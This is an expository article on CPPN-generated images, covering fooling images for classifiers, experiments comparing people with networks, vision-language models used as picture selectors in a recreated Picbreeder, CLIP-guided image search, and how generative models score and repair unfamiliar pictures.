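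Firestone accepts the new result but suspects that it reflects the limits of human eyesight rather than a difference in how people and networks classify what they see. That explanation doesn't work for CPPN pictures, as Firestone agrees, because their shapes are plainly visible. People who reject a classifier's label for a CPPN picture have still seen the pattern, so these pictures are better than static for comparing people with classifiers.

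### From a strange label to a different kind of vision

Nguyen and colleagues took their results as evidence of differences between human and machine vision. Applied to a single picture, the argument is:

1. The classifier labels this pattern "crossword puzzle" with 99% confidence.
2. People who look at the pattern do not say that it is a crossword puzzle.
3. Therefore the classifier does not see as people do.

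The argument also assumes that a system that saw as people do would have answered differently in the classifier's position. But the classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels, which has no option for "it looks like a crossword but isn't one". Firestone's 2020 paper makes this point using psychology's distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does in a given situation). For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Their poor motor control hides what they know, and a limited list of labels could similarly hide what a classifier detects.

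The experiments with people test this premise by putting people in a position closer to the classifier's. The premise is false for pictures such as the chain-link fence, because people given a list of labels choose the same one as the classifier. It looks true for the pictures that people judged least like the named object. People also chose from a list for those pictures and still preferred random labels, so the lack of a "none of these" option cannot explain the disagreement.

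The difference in confidence is harder to interpret. Firestone suggests that a person could be confident that "crossword puzzle" is the best label available, which is roughly what a classifier's confidence means. In an earlier paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (2019), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers asked people to choose among ten labels and then rate their confidence. The ratings were far below the network's 99.6%, but a search had selected the pictures for the network's confidence, not people's. The participants may also have been rating whether the picture really showed the object, rather than whether the label was the best of the ten.

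Even when two systems really do disagree, that does not by itself show that they work in fundamentally different ways, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge. GoogLeNet and AlexNet, for example, disagreed about most of the pictures evolved on AlexNet, although they had trained on the same photographs. For their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues therefore used pictures on which networks agree. From 10,000 evolved CPPN pictures, they took 20 to which at least nine of ten convolutional networks gave the same label with high confidence.

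People's answers followed the same pattern as before. Their agreement with the networks was well above 25% with random foils, consistent with Zhou and Firestone's conjecture, but slightly below 25% with competing labels. People also agreed with one another more than with the networks. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people and current networks process these pictures in fundamentally different ways.

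This is better evidence than a single strange label, but the way the researchers selected pictures widened the gap between how often the networks agreed with each other and how often people agreed with them. The researchers chose pictures because the networks agreed on them, and removed any that looked like real examples of the named object. All ten networks also learned the same labels from ImageNet, whereas people learned to see from very different experience. Testing a network that was trained on other photographs and not used to select the pictures would help to show how much of the gap comes from training. In response to the reviewers, Dujmović and colleagues added that training on data closer to human experience might make networks less susceptible to such images.

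The CPPN experiments most clearly support a difference in how much weight people and these classifiers give to visible features. A few red stitches or an orange curve can make a classifier nearly certain, while people treat them as clues that fit several objects. This difference could come from the architecture, the training images or the way the classifier turns scores into confidence. It doesn't rule out networks as models of human vision in general. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, a later reply to critics, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues themselves expect deep networks to play an important role in such models.

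Agreement between people and a classifier also doesn't establish that they process images in the same way. A program that compared only average colours would also prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob. One way to test whether more than colour and texture is involved would be to build such a simple program and compare its predictions of people's choices with the classifier's. If the classifier's scores predicted those choices no better, colour and texture would be enough to explain the agreement. If they predicted them better, that would support Zhou and Firestone's claim about deeper features, which the comparison with AlexNet's second choice could not do.

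## Vision-language models as describers and selectors

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune also used their search for fooling images to make art. In 2015 they presented the search as a first version of the Innovation Engine, a program meant to keep producing interesting new things without human help. Later projects replaced the classifier with models that relate pictures to words, so their searches don't need a fixed list of labels.

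### The Innovation Engine

Some evolutionary searches reward a picture for differing from earlier ones instead of for reaching a goal. A search that measures difference pixel by pixel can produce new static forever. The Innovation Engine measures difference with a trained network, so the first picture of a church counts as new but another picture of static doesn't.

Lehman, Risi and Clune (2016) describe the 2015 version in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*. Like the search for fooling images, it ran MAP-Elites with ImageNet's 1,000 labels as the categories and a classifier's confidence as the score. But they say many of the results resembled creative depictions of real objects, and the work won an award at a university art show. The same search can produce both fooling images and recognizable ones, because a run ends with up to 1,000 different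 pictures. In the experiments with people, some evolved pictures clearly resembled the named object, while for others people preferred a random label.

The search found some of its pictures through goal switching, in which the offspring of one label's best picture becomes the best for another label. The University of Oslo's *ICCC'24 update*, which describes an Innovation Engine for sound, reports that 63.2% of new bests came from such switches, compared with 17.9% in the original picture experiments.

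Lehman and colleagues extended the engine to solid objects. Their CPPN takes a point's three coordinates and returns a colour and a material density. The program calls it 8,000 times, on a grid of 20 by 20 by 20, and draws the object's surface where the density crosses a threshold. It then renders the object from six angles and multiplies the classifier's six confidences for each label, so the search can't succeed with a pattern that works from only one side. An object with 90% confidence from every angle scores 53%, while one with 99% from five angles and 10% from the sixth scores less than 10%.

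The background colour could also evolve, because a classifier may recognise a fish only against blue. This raised the average confidence significantly, so some of the classifier's confidence in these objects came from the background. Lehman and colleagues also added broader categories such as "dog", scored by summing the confidences for all the breeds. That helped the search, but it often still made no progress on single breeds. After 2.5 million objects, 18.2% of the categories had an object whose average confidence over the six views was above 85%.

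Lehman and colleagues asked 23 volunteers to rank three renderings by their resemblance to a named category, to see whether people agreed with the classifier. The classifier had given that label more than 95% confidence for one rendering and about 20% for another, and the third showed an object evolved for a different label. The volunteers generally ranked them in that order, and the group did not prefer the unrelated object in any of the 20 questions. However, the significant difference reported is between the unrelated object and the other two, and the experiments with random foils showed that an unrelated object is easy to reject. Lehman and colleagues report no separate test between the 95% and 20% renderings, which is needed to tell whether higher confidence means a better likeness.

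They also had five of the objects 3D-printed and ran the classifier on photographs of the prints. It labelled the starfish correctly and the mushroom as a bolete, which is a kind of mushroom. But it labelled the jellyfish as a conch and the hammerhead shark as a hammer, and its closest label for the goldfinch was "lorikeet", ranked fifth.

Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that the engine's criterion for what is interesting is fixed by the label list. In Vice's *How Automating Evolution Could Give Machines Imaginations*, Clune said that a real breakthrough would come from networks that learn without labels. Vision-language models only partly achieve this, because they still learn from what people write about pictures, though not from a list of 1,000 words.

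### From a label to a description

A model that writes freely can give an answer that nobody listed in advance, but it has no single obvious score for the search to raise. One option is the probability the model assigns to its whole answer, which is the product of its words' probabilities. If every word has a probability of 80%, "a pink bird" scores 51% and "a pink bird standing in shallow water" scores 21%, so a search using this score would favour pictures that prompt short, generic answers. Another option is to ask the same question 20 times and count how many answers mention a bird, but someone has to decide whether "flamingo" and "pink bird" match. A third option is to have a CLIP-type model score the picture against the description.

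Jackson Dean's project at the University of Vermont starts from free descriptions. As ngaylinn explained it in March 2026, the procedure is:

1. Draw many CPPN pictures with random parameters.
2. Ask a vision-language model what each one shows.
3. For each different answer, evolve the picture that prompted it, keeping changes that make the model more confident of that answer.

According to ngaylinn, the results look like abstract art. Some are recognisable, such as the pink flamingo-like blobs, but in many others the model "fixates on some small detail of color or texture" and becomes confident of something implausible. The work was unpublished when another participant asked to see the images. ngaylinn called it "very early work in progress" and suggested Dean's earlier paper with Cheney. Dean does not appear to have published a paper on the project since.

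Step 3 rewards confidence rather than likeness, so both kinds of result are to be expected. If a patch of pink is enough to make the model confident, the search need not add a neck and legs. Even the flamingos may depend on colour alone, and their bird-like shape may be a coincidence. A tester can easily check this with a CPPN by changing the hue output and leaving the brightness output alone. If the model still answers "flamingos" when the blobs are green, the shapes matter.

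The procedure also removes hedging. A model might sensibly say that a random picture looks a little like a bird, but the search then selects for a confident "bird". ngaylinn describes the result as a Rorschach test in which "the model always sees a bird". The evolved pictures therefore can't show how cautious the model is about odd pictures in general, though the answers from step 2 could show this if someone kept them all.

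It is also unclear how much the first answer matters. Dean could test this by swapping the descriptions and evolving the picture that prompted "bird" towards "teapot". If the model becomes confident of "teapot" just as quickly, the first answer depends little on the picture, and a search can make the model confident of almost anything. If the model takes much longer, the random picture already contained something that it associates with birds.

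### Gemini in place of Picbreeder's users

Earle and colleagues gave vision-language models a larger role by recreating the Picbreeder website with models that browse, breed, publish and rate the pictures.

Each session begins with a sample of 100 published pictures, 20 from each of five categories: top-rated, best new, most branched, latest and random. The model branches from one of them or starts with random CPPNs, then selects parents for 20 generations and publishes one picture with a title. After every five publications, a fresh copy of the model, with no memory of earlier sessions, rates a sample of the archive from 1 to 5. Ten sessions run in parallel. A full run has 2,000 sessions, and Earle and colleagues repeated each setting six times with different random seeds.

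Sessions had a fixed length because the models published quickly and often when they could stop at any time. They shared minor variations of the same picture even when the prompt warned against it.

The default selector was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could see the current pictures and one earlier turn. Other settings changed its memory, replaced some of its choices with random ones, or began each session with a personality drawn from a pool that another model had written. The table shows what happened, with the same measures as before:

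| Setting | Fit to known objects | Variety of captions | What the archives contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory of earlier turns | 0.082 | 0.632 | Many duplicates |
| One earlier turn (default) | 0.087 | 0.696 | Dozens of versions of foxes and fishbones |
| Ten earlier turns | 0.079 | 0.661 | Large numbers of soda cans |
| A quarter of choices random | 0.088 | 0.717 | More varied but less refined pictures |
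| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.698 | Blocks of similar pictures, one for each personality |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.734 | 10–20% uninterpretable patterns |
| People on Picbreeder | 0.089 | 0.730 | Sharper, more varied pictures |

The soda cans were among the most realistic pictures in the study, yet those archives matched the 1,824 object names no better than those from random selection (0.080). The measure takes the best picture for each name, so hundreds of cans help only with "can" and a few related words. The model's own ratings didn't correct the repetition. Earle and colleagues' interactive page *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) shows the top-rated pictures from one of these runs, and all of them are soda-can lids, with an average rating of 5.00 out of 5. Clearing the rating model's memory evidently doesn't help if that model has the same preferences as the one selecting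 the pictures.

Models also moved from one subject to another in smaller steps than people did on Picbreeder, where a picture of a car descended from a picture of a frog. The interactive page traces a car that the model bred through nine published pictures, beginning with "Chrome Bird", "Driver's Seat", "Dashboard View" and "Vintage Chrome" and ending with "Chrome Streamliner". Six of the nine titles contain the word "chrome", although the system did not show the models earlier titles. The word probably recurs because the pictures' smooth gradients between light and dark look like polished metal. In this case, the model's descriptions were consistent across sessions, and people can see what in the pictures prompted them.

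Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary by the company where several of the researchers work, concludes that people are better than the models at recognising when an accident is worth pursuing. It also says that the models had no "explicit definition of what counts as progress". But their prompt told them to evolve images that resemble familiar objects, whereas Picbreeder's users picked what interested them. A model that follows this instruction has a reason to refine a can but none to abandon it. Removing the instruction would show how much of the gap it causes. However, a run as large as the human archive, with full memory of each session, costs about $10,000, and Earle and colleagues had spent about $150,000 in all.

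### A high score from uninterpretable patterns

The runs with 1,000 personalities got the highest score for variety of captions despite their uninterpretable patterns, and the way the score works helps to explain this. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a one-sentence caption for every picture, and another model turns each caption into a list of numbers. The program then picks 100 representative captions one at a time, always taking the one farthest from those it already has. The score is the largest distance from any caption to its nearest representative:

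$$r = \max_i \, \min_{j \in R} \, d(c_i, c_j)$$

where $c_i$ is the caption of picture $i$, $R$ is the set of 100 representatives and $d$ is the distance between captions.

The program picks representatives that are all at least $r$ apart, and the caption farthest from them is also at least $r$ from each. A high score therefore requires only 101 scattered captions, whatever the rest of the archive looks like. In an archive of 2,000 pictures, the 10–20% that are uninterpretable patterns number 200 to 400, so they alone could supply all 101 captions.

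The patterns could raise the score only if their captions differed from one another. If Gemini had called each of them "an abstract black-and-white pattern", the captions would have been close together and added almost nothing to the score. So either the patterns prompted widely different captions, or the rest of the archive had also become more varied. Recalculating the score without the patterns would show which.

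Earle and colleagues suspect that the patterns work like adversarial attacks. This would fit the personalities, which included "You are searching for a visual representation of 'jealousy'" and similar requests that almost any picture might satisfy. They suggest that a model playing such a role may readily judge that a meaningless form fulfills its preference. The next session, with a different personality, would breed from the same picture and find something else in it. After many sessions, one pattern might suit many preferences at once. One personality liked the look of bad television reception, a preference that directly rewards noise.

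Another weakness of the score is that the same model writes the captions and, by default, selects the pictures. If Gemini 2.5 Pro associates some texture with jealousy, it will select pictures with that texture and describe them as showing jealousy, and the score will count this as a new meaning. Captions written by people, or at least by an unrelated model, would avoid this circularity. Earle and colleagues propose captioning the same picture several times to see whether the descriptions agree.

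The models' lead over people is also tiny. They averaged 0.734 against 0.730, a difference of less than a third of the standard error of the models' average (0.013). Random selection, which produced few recognisable pictures, scored 0.692, only 0.038, or about three standard errors, below the result of years of human choices. Earle and colleagues find the human archive more evocative and more diverse, so the score misses much of what they were trying to measure.

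The personalities also increased visual variety, which is measured from the pictures rather than the captions. With 100 personalities, the archives matched people's archives on fit to known objects (0.089) and still had a caption score of 0.710. Earle and colleagues report the uninterpretable patterns only for the largest pool and say these patterns were virtually absent from the other settings.

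### Qwen and the drift towards texture

The choice of model changed the archives at least as much as the other settings did. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best fit to known objects, significantly better than even the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which tended to refine the same few forms. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite drifted towards fine-grained noise, and two open Qwen3-VL models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, ended up producing almost nothing but such noise.

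Some models may select dense texture because they prefer it or find it easier to justify. A weak selector's inconsistent choices could also produce dense texture by letting mutations pile up, but random selection is the most inconsistent of all, and Earle and colleagues describe its noise as different from the patterns that models selected. According to the interactive page, which compares the patterns with fooling images, a model's preferences "can be satisfied by textures as readily as by objects".

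Krol and McCormack, in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, saw a similar drift with the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and a different kind of picture. They worked with an artist whose software makes abstract line drawings from 17 adjustable numbers. The artist compared 1,500 pairs from a set of 100 drawings, which produced a ranking of all 100. The model then compared all 4,950 possible pairs, following a prompt the artist had written.

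| Method | Rank correlation with the artist | Shared drawings in the top 10 | Shared drawings in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, describing both drawings first | 0.80 | 1 | 9 |
| Qwen, answering without a description | 0.64 | 0 | 1 |
| CLIP, "Good Design" against "Bad Design" | 0.79 | 1 | 9 |
| Best of four complexity formulas | 0.43 | 0 | 2 |

The counts of shared drawings are approximate because Krol and McCormack report the overlap as a fraction of all the drawings in either list. Asking the model to describe the drawings before choosing made a large difference, so describing and selecting are not separate skills for this model. The correlation of 0.80 is less impressive than it sounds because the set mixed random drawings, many of them messy, with ones that people had picked out, and a method can get a high correlation just by telling these groups apart. Evolution breeds mostly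 from the top-ranked drawings, and the model and the artist disagreed about nearly all of them.

The disagreement became clear when the artist used the model to evolve new drawings. After several generations the designs often became too dark and dense, and telling the model to avoid this did not fully fix it. The artist still preferred Qwen to CLIP because its results seemed to follow the prompt. Qwen found some passable butterflies, whereas prompting CLIP with "insect-like form" and "not insect-like form" produced nothing like an insect.

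People can limit such drift by staying involved. In *Navigating Neural Fields with Vision-Language Models*, the model that picks the pictures also proposes the node functions for the next network. It can refer to a set of good pictures and the functions that made them, and a person reviews the final candidates. This is sensible for making art but a drawback for testing a model, because the results reflect the taste of whoever chose the examples as well as the model's responses.

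### CLIP scores and the form of the picture

A CLIP-type model can guide a search by scoring how well a picture matches a text, without generating any text itself. The resulting pictures depend heavily on what the search can adjust.

*Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity* (2021) used CLIP to guide the arrangement of triangles. With 50 triangles and 2,000 steps of evolution, it produced abstract pictures that people could relate to the prompt. Fifty triangles can't produce fine texture, so the search had to raise the score with large shapes. Smith and Colton (Evo* 2021) compared several picture generators under CLIP's guidance. Pictures built from waves were greyish and highly textured, with the composition in the centre of the frame. A coordinate network with sine nodes, a close relative of a CPPN, produced strong colours and better-formed parts, including a dragon's head and skulls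 with eye sockets.

In *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) represent a picture as a layered coordinate network with sine nodes and use gradient descent to adjust its weights until CLIP's features for the picture match a caption. They don't change CLIP or use an image generator. The results below are for 10,000 captions of everyday photographs. A lower FID means the pictures are statistically more like real photographs.

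| What the search adjusts | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 61.4 | 140.1 |
| Pixels, at several resolutions | 22.7 | 161.8 |
| Coordinate network, random starting weights | 46.9 | 92.7 |
| Coordinate network, full method | 38.6 | 72.5 |

Adjusting pixels directly produced the pictures that best matched their captions according to CLIP, but they were much less like photographs than those from either coordinate network. D'Orazio and colleagues attribute the high score to overfitting, meaning that the search raised the CLIP score without producing a good picture. CLIP score alone is therefore a misleading way to choose between these methods.

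The full method starts with a network that reproduces a blurred photograph with a similar caption, and it keeps the result close to CLIP's features for real photographs. The version with random starting weights does neither, so it is the better comparison for CPPNs, and it still did much better than the pixel methods on FID. Representing the picture as a network is only part of the explanation. D'Orazio and colleagues also adjust the layers in order, so that broad shapes settle before fine detail. When they removed this schedule from the full method in a smaller test, stripes appeared early and stayed, and the FID rose from 107.1 to 185.1.

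D'Orazio and colleagues also explain why a perfect match between a picture and a text can be a bad sign. CLIP represents both as lists of numbers, but those for pictures and those for texts occupy slightly different regions, a mismatch known as the modality gap. Real photographs therefore never match their captions exactly. A search that keeps raising the match score pushes the picture out of the region where photographs lie and towards the region of texts. D'Orazio and colleagues counter this by moving the target text's numbers into the photographs' region before the search. Without that step, the score rose but the pictures became cluttered, sometimes with duplicated objects.

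The modality gap may also explain why the pictures Freiberger found match many unrelated texts. A picture whose features lie among those of the texts can be closer to a whole group of captions than any photograph is. Freiberger links the vulnerability to this gap, and found that pictures fitted to a few captions also scored highly for many more with related meanings.

Recognisable results in CPPN experiments are partly due to the encoding. A smooth coordinate network makes it hard to raise a score with scattered pixels, so the search more often has to use shapes and colours that people can see. If Dean's flamingos look like flamingos, that is partly because a CPPN drew them. To measure how much the encoding contributes, researchers could evolve pictures for the same descriptions with a direct encoding and ask people to name the pictures in both sets.

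### Admitting that a picture shows nothing in particular

A useful describer should be able to say that an abstract picture is abstract. The Picbreeder experiment gives only indirect evidence of whether models do this. Every session had to end with a published picture and a title, and the prompt asked for familiar objects, so a title such as "Driver's Seat" may be the best the model could do under those instructions. The captions written for scoring are better evidence, because Gemini wrote them separately from the sessions. The high score of the archives with uninterpretable patterns suggests that Gemini often found something specific to describe in them, but a caption can be specific without claiming that the picture shows an object. For example, "fine concentric ripples" and "a tangle of diagonal threads" differ widely in meaning, yet both can describe abstract patterns.

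Krol and McCormack found that when their prompt demanded a winner from every pair, Qwen could get stuck in endless reasoning if neither drawing was clearly better. Allowing "draw" as an answer prevented this. Letting a model answer "nothing in particular" might similarly reduce the number of objects it invents, though it could also lead the model to give that answer for pictures that do resemble something.

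D'Orazio and colleagues generated pictures from prompts such as "An abstract and unrecognizable object". Their examples let people inspect what CLIP associates with such a phrase, but they don't show how CLIP would score a random CPPN picture against the phrase.

A direct test would use unselected CPPN pictures and ask for a description in neutral words, once with permission to say that there is no object and once without. It would also need photographs of real objects, because otherwise a model that calls everything abstract would get a perfect result. People would have to sort the answers into claims ("a photograph of a bird"), comparisons ("shapes a little like a bird") and plain descriptions of colour and form. Repeating each question several times, as Earle and colleagues suggest for captions, would help identify guesses. A model that answers "bird" ten times out of ten is responding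 to something in the picture, even if people can't find it, while one that answers "bird", "teapot" and "galaxy" in turn is probably guessing.

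## What the pictures can show about image generators

An image generator produces a picture instead of a label or a caption, so a tester can't score it by counting wrong answers. The tester can still give it a picture and check whether it can reproduce the picture, how much probability it assigns to the picture, and whether it repairs a damaged copy correctly or turns it into something familiar.

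No one appears to have published an experiment that gives CPPN pictures to a diffusion, editing or autoencoding model. Any conclusion about how generators treat them is therefore extrapolated from what generators do with other unfamiliar images.

### Searching for an input that gives the picture

Many generators turn a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture $G(z)$. To find out whether a generator can produce a given picture $y$, a tester can search for the list whose output comes closest:

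$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - y \rVert^2$$

Researchers call this search "inversion". If the best output doesn't look like $y$, either the generator can't produce the picture or the search failed to find it. In *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) tested the search on pictures that the generators had made, and it recovered them exactly. When they distorted photographs of faces, the search tended to return an undistorted face close to the original.

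The best-known early study, *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), inverted a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained only on bedrooms. A GAN is a generator that learns by competing with a second network, as Metz and Gulrajani's CPPN did. Searching over $z$ worked poorly because the network had 15 layers, so Bau, Zhu and colleagues searched over the numbers that pass from its early layers to its later ones. The later layers can produce every picture that the whole generator can, and others too. If they can't match a photograph, the whole generator can't either, but a good match doesn't prove that the whole generator could have produced the matching picture.

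The bedroom generator redrew some photographs of other indoor scenes in a bedroom style. A dining table with a white cloth, for example, came out looking like a bed with a white sheet. Outdoor photographs simply came out badly. A second generator, trained on churches, made indoor photographs look like outdoor scenes. These examples show that a generator can replace unfamiliar content with familiar content, but Bau and colleagues did not count how often this happens, and the networks are now old.

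Inversion is less informative for a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, because its starting noise contains as many numbers as the picture. In *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) adjusted the starting noise of a model trained on bedrooms until its output matched the visible parts of a damaged photograph of a face. The early outputs had straight edges and box-like shapes, but after 1,000 adjustments the output was an accurate face. A diffusion model that can reproduce a CPPN picture this way may still never produce anything similar from random noise.

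### Why a simple picture can seem probable

For some generators, researchers can calculate how probable a picture is under the distribution the model has learned. They often express this likelihood as the number of bits per colour value needed to encode the picture with a code based on the model, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a generator called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow needed an average of 3.386 bits per value for its training photographs but 2.389 for photographs of house numbers, which weren't in its training data. That is a difference of about 3,060 bits over the 3,072 values in each picture. Pictures of a single plain colour needed 0.589 bits per value. Two other kinds of generator also needed fewer bits for the house numbers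 than for the training photographs, and averaging five copies of Glow didn't fix this.

For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the preference to the spread of the pixel values. If two sets of pictures have the same average picture, the new set's advantage in log-likelihood is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_c \alpha_c^2\,\big(V_c^{\text{train}} - V_c^{\text{new}}\big)$$

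where $V_c$ is the variance of colour channel $c$, added up over all pixels, and $\sigma$ and $\alpha_c$ belong to the model. The three variances are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for the house numbers. The house numbers therefore have the advantage whatever the model's parameters are.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue that likelihood mainly reflects how simple a picture is. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between a picture's compressed size and its log-likelihood was stronger than −0.9. They also averaged static over increasingly large blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose at every step. However, averaging lowers contrast as well as complexity. Averaging over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels cuts the spread of brightness to a quarter, and Nalisnick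 and colleagues had found that lowering the contrast of ordinary photographs also raises their likelihood.

These explanations make opposite predictions for smooth CPPN pictures at full contrast. If the brightness values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance summed over CIFAR-10's 1,024 pixels is about 85 per channel. That is more than for the photographs, so the formula predicts a lower likelihood. But the pictures also compress well, so the explanation based on compression predicts a higher one.

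A rough calculation supports the second prediction. It uses a simple model that guesses each colour value from the neighbouring pixel and has learned from photographs how large its errors usually are. In pictures 256 pixels wide from a bedroom generator, Jia and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.9615 between adjacent pixels. For the sine network with $s = 5$, the correlation is 0.9992. At equal contrast, the model's squared errors are therefore about 50 times smaller on the CPPN pictures, which saves roughly 0.7 bits per colour value. The CPPN pictures would lose this advantage only at seven times the contrast of the photographs, which is impossible because the range of brightness is limited. Finer patterns would also remove it, since the sine network's correlation falls to 0.9615 at about $s = 36$.

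A generator trained on photographs should assign a higher likelihood to smooth CPPN pictures than to the photographs, and that likelihood should fall as the CPPN's weights grow. A tester could check this in an afternoon by varying the weights and the contrast separately, which isn't possible with blocks of averaged static.

The prediction probably extends to diffusion models. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found that the pictures with the highest density under diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, were blurry or looked like cartoons. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 photographs by their density under five models, one of them a diffusion model, and smoother pictures ranked higher under all five. This was still true of three of the other models after they were retrained on only the 10% of photographs with the lowest density, so a training set full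 of simple pictures can't be the whole cause.

### Correcting for simplicity

Serrà and colleagues correct the likelihood by subtracting the size of the compressed picture:

$$S(x) = -\ell(x) - L(x)$$

Here $-\ell(x)$ is the number of bits per value under the model, and $L(x)$ is the number that an ordinary image compressor needs. A high score means that the compressor encodes the picture well compared with the model, which suggests that the picture came from outside the training distribution. For example, a CPPN picture that takes 1.5 bits per value under the model and 0.8 under the compressor scores 0.7. A photograph that takes 3.4 and 4.0 bits scores −0.6, although the model gives it a much lower likelihood than the CPPN picture.

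The table shows how often each method, using Glow, rated an unfamiliar picture as less familiar than a CIFAR-10 training photograph. Guessing would give 50%.

| Pictures | Likelihood alone | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain colours | 2.4% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.1% | 100% |
| House numbers | 8.3% | 95.0% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 58.2% | 73.6% |
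| Static | 100% | 100% |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 56.4% | 61.8% |

The correction should work well on smooth CPPN pictures, which are more like plain colours than CIFAR-100 photographs. An ordinary compressor overestimates their complexity because it doesn't use the formula behind each picture. For example, the column of blobs worked out by hand earlier needs only five weights and a short description of the wiring. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applies a similar correction to diffusion models.

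A high likelihood also doesn't mean that the generator would often produce such a picture. A program that draws static almost never draws plain grey, even if plain grey is its most likely single picture. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats a likelihood as a warning if it is unusually high or low for the training data. This would catch very smooth CPPN pictures, but it could miss pictures whose weights give them the same likelihood as a typical photograph, which in the rough calculation means an $s$ near 36.

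### Repairing unfamiliar pictures

Generators can repair unfamiliar pictures well if enough of the picture remains. Jia and colleagues hid a random 70% of the pixels in photographs of faces and had the bedroom model fill them in. Its typical error was about 2.3% of the brightness range (32.76 decibels on a standard accuracy scale), compared with about 2.0% (33.78 decibels) for a face model used in the same way.

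The result was very different when they hid one square covering 36% of a photograph of a church. A model trained on faces filled the square with something that looked like part of a face. Less of the picture was missing, but the missing pixels were all in one place. When 70% of the pixels are hidden at random, about 94% of those still have a visible neighbour. But the middle of the square is 77 pixels from the nearest visible pixel, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

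A theory of convolutional networks explains part of this. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (a different Nguyen from the one who evolved fooling images), studied networks that remove noise, sharpen blurred pictures and fill holes. Their formula extends the patchwork account of diffusion models to these tasks. For pixel $m$ of a damaged picture $y$, the predicted colour is

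$$\hat{x}[m] = \sum_x \sum_n w_{mn}(x)\, x[n], \qquad w_{mn}(x) \propto e^{-\lVert y_m - (Ax)_n \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

Here $y_m$ is the patch around pixel $m$, $(Ax)_n$ is the patch around pixel $n$ of training image $x$ after the same kind of damage, and $\sigma$ is the noise level. The weights add up to one, so each restored pixel is a weighted average of training pixels, with the most weight on those whose patches are most similar to $y_m$.

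Nguyen, Do and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 small photographs of faces and tested it on CIFAR-10. At high noise levels, its output was very close to the formula's. At low noise levels, the typical difference between the two was about 40% larger than on faces (about 3 decibels). These figures measure how well the formula predicts the network's output on unfamiliar pictures, and a network can follow the formula closely while restoring a picture badly.

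Their hole-filling task shows how that can happen. The hole was 15 by 15 pixels and the network used 5 by 5 patches, so 121 of the 225 missing pixels had nothing visible in their patch. According to the formula, the best matches for those pixels come from the middle of the damaged training faces, which is also blank. The network would therefore fill the centre of the hole with roughly the average colour of the middle of a face, whatever the rest of the picture showed.

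The formula suggests that a generator would repair smooth CPPN pictures well wherever some nearby pixels are visible. Small patches of these pictures are mostly gentle gradients, which are also common in the cheeks and blurred backgrounds of face photographs. Colours that are rare in the training photographs would probably shift towards more common ones, since the formula can only average colours from those photographs. This is an extrapolation from photographs, and it doesn't cover networks with attention layers.

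In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) detected unfamiliar pictures by hiding part of each one, having a diffusion model fill it in and measuring how much the result differed from the original. When they hid the centre, a model trained on faces added face-like features to other pictures. When they hid alternate squares in a checkerboard pattern, the results contained patches that didn't fit together.

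The result depended heavily on how they measured the difference. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers had a larger pixel error than CIFAR-10 photographs in only 15.5% of comparisons. With a measure based on the features of a trained vision network, house numbers had the larger error in 99.2%. House numbers are fairly plain, so even a poor repair gets most pixels nearly right. Smooth CPPN pictures would have the same problem, so a low pixel error alone would be weak evidence that a model had repaired them well.

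### A completion test with a known answer

A CPPN can supply the true content of any region that a tester hides, which suggests a simple test. What follows is a design, and nobody appears to have run it:

1. Draw several hundred unselected CPPN pictures at different weight scales, using new random seeds, and collect the same number of photographs as a control.
2. Make three damaged copies of each picture, one with scattered pixels hidden, one with a narrow strip hidden and one with a large square hidden.
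3. Have the model complete every copy ten times, with no text prompt or with a neutral one such as "continue the picture".
4. Compare the completions with the original, with simple interpolation from the surrounding pixels, and with other CPPN pictures that agree with the visible part.

A completion that differs from the original need not be wrong, because many pictures can share the same visible part. For a sine network with many nodes, a tester can calculate how much freedom is left. If a hidden pixel has one visible pixel at distance $d$ on each side, the fraction of its variance that they leave undetermined is

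$$1 - \frac{2\rho(d)^2}{1 + \rho(2d)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation derived earlier. At $s = 5$ in a picture 256 pixels wide, this is about 1% in the middle of a strip 20 pixels wide and 35% in a strip 51 pixels wide. The other visible pixels reduce it further. A narrow strip thus has practically one right answer, while a large square has many. For other CPPNs, the tester can estimate the range of answers by fitting many random networks to the visible part.

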